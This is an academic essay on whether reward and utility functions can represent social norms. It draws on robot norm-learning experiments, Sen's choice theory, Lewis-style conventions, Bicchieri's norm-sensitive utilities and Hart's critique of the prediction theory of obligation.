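A set of norms, together with the roles, actions and objects it refers to, is called an institution. The store example starts with one role, Buyer, and three norms. The buyer must take the goods and not something else, must pay at the place for paying, and must take the goods before paying. Neither the role nor the norms refer to a particular robot or shop. A separate table, called the grounding, specifies that the robot Robby is the Buyer, a pack of batteries is the Goods, and a wireless money transfer counts as Pay.

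While the robot acts, the software checks the record of events against each norm and classifies the norm as fulfilled, violated or neither. In the simplest version, the robot receives a reward of 1 once it has fulfilled every norm, and only a tiny penalty per step before that. Tomic and colleagues later added two norms requiring the buyer to leave through the door and to pay before leaving. The robot then received 0.2 for each of the five norms it fulfilled and another 1 for fulfilling them all, but a violation stopped the rewards for the remaining norms.

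One study trained robots in a simulated shop with 13 items, using the simplest reward. When the robot's input described everything in the shop in detail, which took 162 numbers, the robot learned to comply in only one of ten training runs. When the input described in detail only the things that filled a slot in the institution, such as the Goods, it took 39 numbers, and the robot learned to comply in nearly every run.

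The slots also allowed the learned policy to be reused in new tasks. Tomic and colleagues changed one entry in the grounding, from batteries to a drill, and the robot bought the drill without further training. They then moved the policy to a factory yard, where a slower robot had to lift a box off a conveyor belt and leave it at the hatch of a container. The box was now the Goods, and leaving it at the hatch counted as Pay. The robot succeeded in most episodes, while robots trained there from scratch had learned almost nothing after four million steps.

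For example, if the manager of a care home decided that volunteers may go to the front of the queue, she could add a line to the grounding that puts volunteers in the role of staff, and the software would adjust the rewards.

I would not read too much into the factory result, however.

Nobody in the yard sells the box or loses anything if the robot fails to "pay". Only a pattern of movement carried over, in which the robot fetches an object and takes it somewhere in a set order. Whoever writes the grounding decides what counts as paying. In a care home, the hard cases are often about what counts as what, for example whether a nurse who has clocked off but answers a resident's call is still staff on duty. Tomic and colleagues also acknowledge that the framework handles one institution at a time, while the nurse in the queue has to follow the home's hygiene rules and ordinary good manners too.

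Nobody could also recover the norms from the rewards alone. If a robot receives 0.2 for paying and 0.2 for leaving by the door, the two numbers are identical even though the norms differ. The roles are specified in the institution, from which the reward is computed.

### Preferences or the standards of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also use roles to argue about what machines should be aligned with. They dispute the assumption that a system behaves well if it satisfies people's preferences, as represented by a reward or utility function.

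Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so preferences change as people learn, differ between contexts, and depend partly on the norms around them, including oppressive ones. When someone's preferences conflict, the preferences alone don't determine which of them a machine should follow, so a further standard is needed. For a machine with a job, they propose the standards of that job. A system with one task should meet the criteria for that task, and a general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't pretend to know the answer to a hard personal choice and may refuse to harm third parties. They want everyone with a stake in these standards to negotiate them.

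They add that developers already do something like this under another name. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns a reward function that predicts their judgments, and developers train the first model to earn more of that reward. These people usually answer questions such as which output is more helpful or less harmful, so they apply a standard and hardly consider what they would like for themselves. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* takes up this point and adds that the training signal does not update as users and the world change.

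Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss several replies from defenders of preferences and call them partial solutions. One is to satisfy the preferences people would have if they were better informed. This helps when people change their minds after learning something, but not when they have only adapted to bad circumstances. A resident who has stopped asking for company because nobody ever came may not be missing any facts. Another reply is to let a person's utility depend on other people's utilities, or on the norms themselves. A utility function can then include a norm's influence on that person, but it gives no way to judge whether the norm ought to have that influence.

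This argument counts more against preferences than against reward functions. RLHF still trains a reward function, and if the judgments behind it apply a standard, the function is a learned representation of that standard for one role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede this for narrow systems. They object to using the function elsewhere, because a reward learned from judgments about how well a model follows instructions is unlikely to be a good guide outside that context. The robot that had watched only visitors failed in the same way.

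### The last apple

What counts as acceptable can also depend on what else is available. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, gave the standard example, which Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, quote and analyse. At a dinner table, someone can take the last apple in the basket (y) or take nothing (x). She would like the apple, but she takes nothing, out of politeness. Had there been two apples (y and z), she would have taken one. Write C(S) for what she chooses from a set of options S, which economists call a menu:

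$$C(\{x,y\}) = \{x\} \qquad C(\{x,y,z\}) = \{y\}$$

These choices violate condition α, which Sen had formulated in earlier work. It requires that an option chosen from a larger menu also be chosen from any smaller menu that still contains it. She chooses y from the larger menu but not from the smaller one, which lacks z but still contains y.

No ranking of x, y and z can produce both choices. A utility function u that did so would need u(x) > u(y) for her first choice and u(y) > u(x) for her second, and adding z doesn't change the utility of x or y. Yet her behaviour is not confused. Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

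Adding an option to a menu can also reverse a choice by giving the chooser information. In another of Sen's examples, which Bossert and Suzumura also discuss, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. This reversal also violates condition α. Here he learns something about the house from the extra option, whereas the second apple in the apple example matters because it changes how taking the first one affects other people. A machine that observes only the choices cannot distinguish a norm from a piece of information. It would need to, because a guest who already knew about the cocaine would stay at home even if offered only tea.

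A reward that scores only what the robot ends up holding fails for Sen's reason, because it scores an apple the same whether or not it was the last one. But the usual reward R(s, a, s′) also takes the state as an input, and the state can record how many apples are in the bowl. Suppose the robot gets 3 for taking an apple and loses 5 if that leaves the bowl empty. With one apple left, taking it earns −2 and leaving it earns 0, so the robot leaves it. With two left, taking one earns 3, so the robot takes one. Sen's example is therefore a problem for rankings that ignore which other options are available, but an ordinary Markov reward avoids it if the designer includes the number of apples in the state.

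### Which premise to give up

Sen's argument against a ranking depends on three premises:

1. Her two choices are both reasonable.
2. A ranking represents her choices only if whatever she picks ranks above everything else on the menu.
3. The apple y is the same option on both menus.

Few people would give up the first. That would mean telling her that consistency requires her either to take the last apple or to go without one when there are plenty.

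Bossert and Suzumura give up the second. They represent a norm as a set N of forbidden pairs, each made up of a menu and an option that nobody may choose from it. For the apples, N contains a single pair:

$$N = \{(\{x,y\},\, y)\}$$

The person first removes the options the norm forbids, then picks the best of the rest. When the menu has one apple, the norm rules it out, so she takes nothing. When it has two, every option remains and she takes an apple. Both choices now fit a single ranking in which an apple is better than nothing, as she would say herself. This resembles the hybrid of explicit norms and reward that Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz prefer.

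The more common reply gives up the third premise. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different outcomes, and she ranks them differently:

$$u(\text{one of two}) = 2 \qquad u(\text{nothing}) = 1 \qquad u(\text{the last one}) = 0$$

Both of her choices now maximise u. They no longer conflict with condition α, because the apple she turned down and the one she accepts on the other menu count as different options.

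The philosopher John Broome argues that two outcomes count as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. This rules out treating an apple on a Tuesday as a new kind of thing merely to excuse an odd choice. But to apply Broome's rule, one must already know that emptying the bowl can matter, and in this case it matters because of the norm. The description of the outcome need not mention any norm, since anyone can see that a bowl is empty, but somebody had to pick that fact over others, such as the colour of the bowl.

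Dietrich and List (2016) build this selection into their theory in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*. A person pays attention to only some properties of the options and chooses the option whose salient properties she most prefers. The context can affect her choice in two ways. It can change which properties are salient to her, or the salient properties can themselves involve the context, such as whether an option conforms to a norm that applies there. The polite guest is an example of the second. She cares about getting an apple and about not taking the last one, and she gives more weight to not taking the last one.

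Philosophers use the same device on whole moral theories and call it consequentialising. They start with any theory that classes acts as permitted or forbidden, count the acts themselves as part of the outcomes, and rank the outcomes so that permitted acts always lead to the best ones available. A rule against lying becomes a low rank for outcomes in which one has lied. The ranking usually has to be specific to one person. Suppose the robot could stop five visitors from pushing in by pushing in once itself. If every instance of pushing in is equally bad, the best outcome is the one in which the robot pushes in. Most people think the rule forbids this, so the robot's ranking has to treat its own pushing in as worse than that of five other people. This is easy to represent in a reward function, which normally scores only one agent's steps. But each visitor then needs a ranking in which their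 own pushing in comes last, so representing the one rule they all follow takes as many rankings as there are people.

### A method that fits everything

The obvious objection is that redescription succeeds too easily. Take any pattern of choices at all, however silly, and count each option on each menu as a separate outcome. Then define

$$u(S, w) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w \in C(S) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

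Maximising u reproduces the choices exactly. This works for the polite guest, but also for someone following an arbitrary rule, such as always taking the fruit whose name comes first in the alphabet unless it's raining. The bare compliance reward is built the same way, with histories in place of menus. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar complaint about utility functions in general. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, one utility function that explains the purchases assigns 1 to exactly that sequence. They also point out that even an "agent" that does nothing maximises some utility function.

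The objection is right about explanation. If u was derived from the choices, it cannot explain them, and it predicts nothing because no behaviour could have conflicted with it. Bossert and Suzumura's method can be misused in the same way because it barely restricts N. Someone who puts every unchosen option into N can "explain" any behaviour with a ranking that is indifferent between all options.

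Even if the charge of emptiness is correct, a reward function can still produce the conduct, so in the behavioural sense it can represent norms that depend on role or on the available options. An engineer who knows the norm and wants a robot to follow it doesn't need the reward to explain the norm.

The charge matters a great deal for a learner. Ten dishes on a sideboard make 1,023 possible menus and 5,120 pairs of a menu and a dish. If the learner has a separate number for each pair, it learns nothing about the other menus from watching choices from a thousand of them. It can generalise only if something restricts the descriptions in advance, and that restriction also makes it possible for the theory to be wrong. Suppose the only norm is "don't take the last apple", and someone takes an apple from a bowl of two but nothing from a bowl of three. Bossert and Suzumura's theorem shows that no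 ranking fits these choices under that norm. The norm forbade none of the apples in the bowl of three, so by taking nothing she treated "nothing" as at least as good as every apple. "Nothing" should therefore have been among her choices from the bowl of two as well. An observer would have to look for a different norm or conclude that her preferences had changed.

The dispute is therefore about who chooses the properties, and on what evidence. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks what makes a property "selected" when an agent's choice is said to depend on selected properties. Suppose someone prefers coffee to peppermint tea for the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. The hypothesis that she selects by cup colour predicts the same choices, although the colour is not a reason for her. The two hypotheses would predict different choices with a different set of cups,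 but a robot that watches one kitchen may never see a different set. The blue tunics at the snack queue pose the same problem.

Bossert and Suzumura discuss an earlier proposal by Nick Baigent and Wulf Gaertner for the norm against taking the single largest piece. In its formal version, a chooser who likes one option best takes her second choice instead. This works for slices of cake, since almost everyone wants the largest. But if the choice is between an apple and an orange, someone who prefers apples has to take the orange, which isn't polite if everyone else at the table was hoping for it. The norm is about what other people want, which the formula leaves out.

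A robot could make a worse mistake with the property "takes the last one". If it has learned from a fruit bowl that this carries a penalty of 5, it may leave the last clean towel on the shelf or the last dose of painkiller in the cabinet while a resident waits for it. Watching people choose fruit would not prevent this mistake, but a verbal explanation might, because the person who explains the rule about apples usually also says that it is about leaving some for others. A reward can therefore represent these norms in the learnable sense only if the designer or some other source has supplied roughly the right properties, and if the evidence includes cases in which the rival properties imply different choices.

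Whether a norm is represented in the structural sense depends largely on which premise the designer gave up. Suppose a resident notices that the robot never takes the last apple and asks whether something is wrong with it. If the robot simply ranks "one of two" above "nothing" and "nothing" above "the last one", its ranking would be the same if last apples tended to be bruised, so the ranking doesn't show which reason applies. In Bossert and Suzumura's version, the ranking contains the liking for apples and N contains the prohibition, so the robot could answer that the apple is fine but taking it would be rude. In *Reasons, rationality, and choice*, List similarly describes the aim of his work with Dietrich as an explicit model of the reasons behind choices. Rewards can be computed from such a model, just as the rewards in the simulated store came from written norms, but anyone who wants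 the robot's reason has to look at the model rather than the numbers.

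## Norms that exist only because a group shares them

Someone can have a good reason to leave the last apple even if nobody else at the table would do the same. But nobody has a reason to drive on the right unless other people do. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis used game theory to explain regularities that people keep up because they expect others to. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his central example, in which two players each choose between two options and get 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. For two drivers who meet on a narrow road, the payoffs are as follows, with yours first:

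| | The other keeps left | The other keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| You keep left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| You keep right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If two approaching drivers both keep left, neither gains by switching alone, and the same is true if both keep right. Both patterns are therefore equilibria, and both are worth the same to everyone. Someone who knew only the drivers' payoffs, even exactly, could not tell which side to drive on. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967, with no change in how much drivers wanted to avoid collisions.

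Lewis's full definition of convention, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out, requires more than an equilibrium. Everyone conforms to a regularity and expects everyone else to conform. They have roughly the same preferences, and if all but one conform, each prefers that the last person conform too. They would also have had the same conditional preference for some other regularity, which is why conventions are arbitrary. All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

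An engineer can easily write a reward for driving on the right, so conventions pass the behavioural test. Inferring the reward from behaviour is harder. Suppose a machine watches recordings of French traffic. One reward that would explain them penalises collisions and treats the other drivers as part of the environment. A car with this reward keeps right because the other drivers do. Another reward that would explain them gives a point for every minute on the right. In Britain, the first car moves to the left once it has a correct model of British drivers, while the second drives into oncoming traffic. The first reward is closer to what French drivers want, but it doesn't contain the convention, which is in the car's model of other people.

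### Learning a convention from a few observations

*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) tests what happens when an agent learns from rewards in a simulator and then joins a group that already has a convention. In the paper's traffic game, ten agents move around a grid. Each agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, −5 for hitting another agent, and −0.1 for hitting a wall. All ten learn together by trial and error for 800,000 episodes.

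Lerer and Peysakhovich trained groups of agents to drive, and over 20 training runs some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. These conventions were incompatible, so an agent that did well with the partners it had trained with earned less when the researchers moved it into a group with the other convention. The reward was correct, and longer training on it would not have helped, because each agent had already learned to drive well among its own partners.

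Their remedy was to add a few observations of the existing group, each consisting of a situation and what an agent did in it. Agent i then maximises

$$J_i(\pi) + \lambda \sum_{(s,a)\in D_i} \log \pi_i(a \mid s)$$

where J is its expected reward in the game and D contains the observations. The second term is larger the more probable the policy makes the observed actions, and λ, the weight on this term, was 1 in the experiments. Twenty observations, two for each agent, were enough to steer training to the side of the road that the group used. An agent that only imitated those 20 moves drove badly, since they contain little information about how to reach a goal.

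The combination works because Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that the group is already at some equilibrium. Many policies fit 20 observed moves, but far fewer of them are equilibria, so even a small sample narrows the candidates considerably.

A second game had many more possible conventions. A speaker sees which of three coloured landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, who has to go there. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, and agents that had trained separately could not understand each other. Imitation alone was enough to train a speaker, which only needs to learn three symbols. Imitation alone failed badly for listeners, which also have to learn to move, but combining reward with a fairly small number of observations worked.

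The third game was a Stag Hunt, in which the conventions are not equally good. Two agents on a grid of 64 cells can each collect plants worth 1, or they can step on a stag at the same moment and earn 5 each. Stepping on it alone earns nothing. Early in training a partner rarely turns up at the right time, so agents learn to stick to plants. Training on reward alone never produced joint hunting in any run. With a moderate number of observations of hunters, the agents often learned to hunt, and so earned more by their own reward than they did when they trained on that reward alone. (To produce any hunters to observe, Lerer and Peysakhovich first had to train some agents with plants worth nothing and a small payment for hunting alone.)

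Defenders of reward functions can fairly claim these results as support, because the agents still maximise the game's rewards. But those rewards were the same in every group, so the agents had to learn which side to drive on from the observations. The existing groups were also trained networks, not people, and Lerer and Peysakhovich only studied games in which nobody is tempted to break the convention.

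*Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) takes up the same problem and explains why the observations help. Each convention has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training ends in that convention, and observations enlarge the basin of the group's own convention. Lerer and Peysakhovich had proved this for a simple learning rule, in games where an agent has more reason to follow a convention the more consistently its partner follows it. The 2020 paper also distinguishes adopting an existing convention from behaving in a way that designers chose in advance to suit people's preferences. If residents of a care home happen to keep left in the corridor, a robot that follows a general preference for keeping right will get in their way.

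### When one convention is better for everyone

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden used a game called Hi-Lo to argue that the problem would remain even if each agent were rewarded for the good of the group instead of receiving its own payoff. Two nurses lose sight of each other during a fire drill, and each has to guess where the other will go. Each gets 2 if both go to the main door, 1 if both go to the side door, and nothing if they go to different doors.

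| | Each nurse's own payoff | Each nurse's payoff if she cares only about the total |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the main door | 2 | 4 |
| Both at the side door | 1 | 2 |
| At different doors | 0 | 0 |

Nearly everyone would go to the main door, but meeting at either door is an equilibrium. A nurse who expects her colleague at the side door does best to go there too. This is still true if she maximizes their total payoff instead of her own, because the side door then yields 2 and the main door yields 0, so selfishness isn't the obstacle. Each nurse should go to the main door if she expects the other to go there, but the other's choice depends on the same kind of expectation, so neither has a starting point for her reasoning.

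Bacharach and Sugden's answer is team reasoning. Each nurse asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what she will do?" She ranks the pairs of actions, sees that the best pair has both nurses at the main door, and does her part. She doesn't have to predict her colleague's choice first, but she does need some confidence that her colleague is thinking as a member of the same team. On this view, no choice of individual payoffs can replace the change in the question each nurse asks.

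Defenders of individual reasoning have two main replies. Harsanyi and Selten proposed payoff dominance, the principle that rational players choose an equilibrium if it is better for all of them than any other equilibrium. Schelling and Lewis relied on salience, the idea that some options stand out and each player expects the other to notice. An individual calculation can also guide the choice. A nurse who thinks her colleague is equally likely to be at either door expects a payoff of 2 × ½ = 1 from the main door and ½ from the side door. The main door is the better choice whenever the chance that her colleague is there exceeds one third.

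Defenders of team reasoning can answer that payoff dominance already relies on their idea, because it compares what the players would receive as a group. They can add that the calculation treats the colleague as choosing doors at random, although she is supposed to be as rational as the player. These are good points about what justifies the choice, but both sides predict that people will choose the main door, so observing people play Hi-Lo won't show which side is right.

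Team reasoning has a more important limit when applied to social norms. It can't determine whether to drive on the left or the right, because the team does equally well either way. It can also give a newcomer the wrong answer, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) points out, many norms are inefficient and even widely unpopular. If the staff always meet at the side door because the main door used to stick, a robot that works out the best plan for the team will wait alone at the main door.

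### A preference that depends on other people

Conventions like these are easy to keep, since breaking them usually hurts the person who does it. But many social norms require people to do something they would rather avoid. Suppose two residents, Anna and Ben, share a small kitchen. Each can clean up after cooking or leave the mess to the other. If both clean, each gets 2. If only one cleans, that person gets 0 and the other gets 3. If neither cleans, each gets 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains 1 by leaving the mess, whatever the other does, so they both leave it and end up with 1 each.

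Making each of them care about the total is an improvement here. The total is 4 if both clean, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does, so Anna should always clean. But she would then clean even for someone who never does, which few kitchen norms require. Bicchieri and Sontuoso's *Game theoretic accounts of norms* objects on similar grounds to modelling norms as concern for others' welfare. Such a utility function can explain why people like equal shares, but not preferences that depend on beliefs, such as wanting to be nice to others if you believe they will be nice too.

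The best case for representing a norm as an individual utility function includes this dependence on the group. In *A taste for fairness*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2005) defines a rule as a social norm in a group if enough members know that it applies to a type of situation and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must have empirical expectations, meaning they believe that enough others follow the rule. They must also have normative expectations, meaning they believe that enough others expect them to follow it, and possibly that those others may punish them if they don't. A norm exists if enough people have this conditional preference, and the group follows it if the conditions are also met for enough of these people.

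A norm can exist even when nobody visibly follows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study of the Ik, a people whose hunters went out alone during a famine so that nobody could expect them to share. A machine that watched them would probably infer that they preferred to hunt alone, and miss the sharing norm that explains why they did.

Bicchieri's utility function gives a person her material payoff minus a penalty for violations:

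$$U_i(s) = \pi_i(s) - k_i \max_{j}\,\max_{m \neq j}\left\{\pi_m\big(s_{-j}, N_j(s_{-j})\big) - \pi_m(s),\; 0\right\}$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- s is what everyone does, and πᵢ(s) is the material payoff of person i.
- N_j(s₋ⱼ) is what the norm tells person j to do, given what the others are doing. The formula skips anyone whom the norm gives no instruction.
- The expression in braces is what person m loses because j did something else.
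- kᵢ, which is zero or more, is person i's sensitivity to the norm.

The formula takes the largest loss that any violation causes to someone other than the violator, and multiplies it by k.

In the kitchen, let the norm be "clean up if the other one does". If Anna leaves a mess while Ben cleans, she gets 3, but Ben gets 0 instead of the 2 he would have had. Her utility is therefore 3 − 2k. Cleaning would give her 2, so cleaning is her best reply to a partner who cleans if

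$$2 > 3 - 2k, \quad \text{that is, if } k > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

With k = 1 for both residents, the game becomes:

| | Ben cleans | Ben leaves the mess |
|---|---|---|
| Anna cleans | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
| Anna leaves the mess | 1, −2 | 1, 1 |

The victim's utility falls as well, because the penalty applies no matter who broke the norm. If neither cleans, there is no penalty, because the norm doesn't require anyone to clean when their partner leaves a mess. The game now has two equilibria, one in which both clean and one in which neither does. Bicchieri claims more generally that a norm turns this kind of conflict into a coordination problem. *Social norms and cooperation* similarly finds that a strong enough preference for complying with norms makes cooperation an equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma played once, without communication or sanctions.

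The role of empirical expectations becomes clearer if Anna isn't sure about Ben. Suppose she thinks he will clean with probability p. Cleaning gives her 2p − 2k(1 − p) on average, and leaving the mess gives her (3 − 2k)p + (1 − p). Cleaning is better when

$$p > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4k}$$

With k = 1, she should clean up only if she is more than 75 per cent sure that he will too. The threshold falls as k rises but always stays above one half, so under this norm nobody, however conscientious, should clean up for someone who will probably leave a mess. A utility function that takes p as an input behaves this way, whereas a reward for cleaning would not.

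### Evidence that expectations matter

Bicchieri mainly tests her account on games in which one person divides money. She discusses an experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang in which people could take 6 dollars and leave a stranger with 1, or take 5 and leave the stranger with 5. Of those who saw these amounts, 74 per cent chose the even split. Another version hid the stranger's payoff, which was equally likely to be 1 or 5 whichever option participants chose. They could look it up in private at no cost, but 56 per cent took the 6 dollars without looking.

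No fixed sensitivity to the norm, k, can explain both choosing the even split and taking 6 without looking. In Bicchieri's formula, choosing the even split requires 5 > 6 − 4k, so k must be above 0.25. Taking 6 without looking is worth 6 − 2k on average, while looking and then choosing fairly is worth 5.5, so preferring not to look requires k to be below 0.25. A rival model with a fixed dislike of inequality has the same problem. Bicchieri's explanation is that k stays the same, but participants who can avoid looking don't think the norm applies, since few people would expect them to look.

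That explanation fits, but it comes after the fact, and she warns that people can explain any data by adjusting the utility function. N could become as flexible as the redescribed outcomes in the previous section. But her account also makes a riskier prediction, that most people will take the 6 dollars even when they see all the amounts, if they know that the stranger doesn't know about the game.

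A later experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez measured expectations directly. The first player could offer an even split of 10 dollars, offer 8 to 2 in their own favour, or let a coin decide between the two, and the second player could reject the result. Most participants believed that most others thought both the even split and the coin were fair. The experiment varied what the second player knew but kept the possible amounts the same. First players used the coin most often when the second player knew about it and could see whether they had used it. They preferred the even split when the second player didn't know the coin existed. When the second player knew about the coin but couldn't tell whether it had been tossed, 8 to 2 was the most common choice. This last result could also come from people who only want to look fair, so the experiment is better evidence that expectations affect behaviour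 than that people respect them.

Even the names given to players or actions can change how people behave. If experimenters call the two players "seller" and "buyer", sellers offer less and buyers accept it. Bicchieri attributes this to the different expectations people have in a market. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews a growing body of research in which people respond to the words that describe an action, especially words that raise moral concerns. A reward function based only on the resulting amounts of money cannot reproduce these effects.

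### Measuring the norm separately

Krupka and Weber (2013) measured N in one group of people and used it to predict what another group would do, so that N couldn't be adjusted afterward to explain any behavior. The first group read about several versions of the dictator game, in which one person decides alone how to divide money with another. They rated how socially appropriate each possible division was, and Krupka and Weber paid them for giving the same rating as most others who read about the same version. A rater who personally saw nothing wrong with keeping everything therefore earned more by reporting what she thought the others would say.

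The second set then played the games. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the ratings predicted how closely they followed the norm in each version. In an experiment by Schram and Charness, telling dictators what a group of uninvolved people thought they should do affected their choices. This is better evidence that the expectations cause the behavior, because the experimenters changed the expectations themselves.

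Ratings like these fit easily into a utility function. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov describe a family of models in which people weigh what they want against what a commonly known norm says they ought to do, so that each outcome has both a payoff and a normative value. In its simplest form, the utility of action a is

$$u(a) = \text{money}(a) + \gamma\,N(a)$$

Here N(a) is the group's rating of an action and γ is the weight this person gives it. Suppose γ is 4, and the group rates an even split of 10 dollars at 0.5 and keeping everything at −0.5. Keeping everything is worth 10 − 2 = 8 and splitting is worth 5 + 2 = 7, so she keeps the money. In another version, both players start with 5 dollars and she may take the other person's share. If the group rates taking it at −1, doing so is worth 10 − 4 = 6, less than the 7 for an even split, so she leaves it. Her choice changes because the group's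 ratings differ, while the possible final amounts and her γ stay the same.

Lopez (2008) proposes a related model in which some people have principles, and self-interested people may comply because they fear sanctions from the principled ones. He finds this model more consistent with the evidence than the standard model of self-interest across seven kinds of game, including market games.

The utility function can therefore contain the norm, and because it predicts successfully, it is more than a redescription. It still needs a separate measurement of N for each situation. The ratings themselves also come from a coordination game, in which raters would earn just as much if they all called every action "very appropriate". Krupka and Weber's method works because the shared norm is the most obvious thing for raters to agree on. When people are unsure which norm applies, the most common rating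 may hide real disagreement.

### Norms as shared signals

Another approach keeps the individual payoffs simple and puts the norm in a signal that everyone can see. It uses Robert Aumann's idea of a correlated equilibrium, in which each player acts on a signal and nobody gains by ignoring their signal while the others follow theirs. A traffic light is the usual example. The economist Herbert Gintis compared a social norm to a choreographer who gives each person a part that they are willing to dance if the others dance theirs.

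In the snack queue, suppose two residents reach the trolley and each can push or hold back. If only one pushes, that resident gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, they share and get 1 each. If both push, they quarrel and each loses 1. The signal is who arrived first, and the rule is "push if you arrived first, otherwise hold back". The first resident gets 2 and would get only 1 by holding back. The second gets 0 and would lose 1 by pushing. Neither gains by breaking the rule, so it is a correlated equilibrium. If each arrives first half the time, both average 1. Without a signal, the best they can do if both follow the same rule and neither gains by deviating is to push at random half the time, which averages only ½ each.

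(The quarrel has to be costly enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a similar rule, Sugden's convention that whoever already has an item keeps it, with payoffs of ½ each for a fight and 0 for giving way. With those numbers, the person without the item would do better to fight.)

This account represents roles and situations well, because "arrived first" or "on duty" can be the signal. It also explains how self-interested people can have norms without valuing them for their own sake. But the opposite rule, under which the last to arrive goes first, has the same payoffs and is also an equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Francesco Guala defines an institution as a correlated equilibrium of a game with other possible equilibria. A robot that knew what every resident wanted from the trolley would still have to find out whether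 they take turns in order of arrival, age or room number.

Correlated equilibria also leave out part of what people mean by a norm. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected to Lewis that rational agents could follow one of his conventions without thinking that anyone *ought* to follow it. Lewis had anticipated this objection, arguing that conventions tend to become norms because someone who breaks one acts against his own preferences and those of other people, who will reproach him for it. Gilbert answered that a tendency is not enough, since a convention could exist without it. The same objection applies to the queue. The payoffs explain why the second resident holds back, but not why someone who isn't hungry would be indignant if he failed to hold back.

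### Identical utilities, different norms

Suppose the residents of two care homes all have the kitchen payoffs above, with k = 1. In one home, residents expect each other to clean up and do so, while in the other they neither expect it nor do it. Both groups are at an equilibrium, even though all the residents have the same utility function. A robot with a perfect copy of one resident's utility function would still need to know which home it was in to tell whether to wash the pan.

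A defender of individual utility can say that expectations are also facts about individuals, so nothing in this example requires a group mind. That is true, and Bicchieri's definition refers only to what individuals know, prefer and believe. But the beliefs that make the difference are about other people, and adding up everyone's preferences will not reveal them. In one survey that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. An assistant that asked each landlord only about his own wishes would find no trace of the obstacle that couples might expect to meet. (Critics of current training methods for language models raise a similar objection, which a later section examines.)

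A utility function can therefore contain a norm if it takes beliefs about others as an input, but the norm itself is a fact about the group. This gives a designer a reason to store the weight on a norm separately from the norm. The weight, k or γ, can stay the same when the robot moves to another home, while N and the robot's estimate of what people do have to come from the people there. Norm-augmented Markov games, described in a later section, make this separation explicit. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay goes further, concluding that encoding norms in advance will almost surely fail and that AI systems need "normative competence", the ability to detect social sanctions, work out which behaviour prompted them and adjust.

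The robot's own behaviour can also change what it is trying to learn. Residents with k = 1 clean up only if they are more than 75 per cent sure that the next person will. Suppose the home brings in robots to cook for residents too frail to do it themselves, and they account for a third of kitchen use but never clean up. Even if every resident still cleans, the chance that the next user will clean up is only two thirds. Once the residents notice, each is better off leaving the mess, and the norm collapses although nobody's utility function has changed.

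## Sanctions, prices and obligations

A resident may clean the shared kitchen because she thinks she ought to, or only to avoid a scolding. If norms were only expected penalties such as scoldings, reward functions could represent them easily, because a reward function can include expected penalties.

In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised lawyers to look at the law as a "bad man" would. The bad man doesn't care about right and wrong, but he wants to stay out of prison and keep his money, so he wants to know what the courts are likely to do to him. Holmes described a legal duty as a prediction that a court will make people suffer if they do, or fail to do, certain things. He added that the bad man sees no difference between a fine and a tax of the same amount. The English legal philosopher John Austin had also emphasised penalties in *The Province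 of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832). He analysed laws as the general commands of a sovereign who threatens harm to anyone who disobeys. On his account, having a duty means being liable to that harm. Both men were writing about law, but the other residents can easily be put in the place of the court.

H. L. A. Hart argued against reducing obligations to threats of punishment in *The Concept of Law* (1961). If a gunman threatens to shoot you unless you hand over your money, you are obliged to do it, but nobody would say that you have an obligation to. Obligations can also exist without a real threat. A man with a duty to report for military service still has that duty even if he has bribed the police and is certain to escape.

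Hart also objected that the prediction theory misdescribes the people who do the punishing. When members of a group criticise someone for breaking a rule, they treat the violation as both their reason and their justification. An outsider could predict the criticism well just by observing that it tends to follow violations. But a resident deciding whether to tell off a visitor for pushing in wants to know whether he deserves it, not to predict her own behaviour.

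Hart accepted that every group contains some people who care only about penalties. He also thought that rules impose obligations when serious social pressure backs them, but he denied that an obligation consists only of that pressure. Holmes's view may be closer to Hart's than it seems, since Holmes was advising lawyers, whose clients pay them for predictions.

### Fear and acceptance

The shoplifting example of Arnold and colleagues, in which an agent can steal a trinket worth 60 or buy it for 30, is a good test of the bad man's reasoning. A thief keeps the trinket even if the shop catches him, but then he also pays a penalty F. If the chance of that is p, stealing is worth 60 − pF, which is more than the 30 from buying whenever

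$$p < \frac{30}{F}$$

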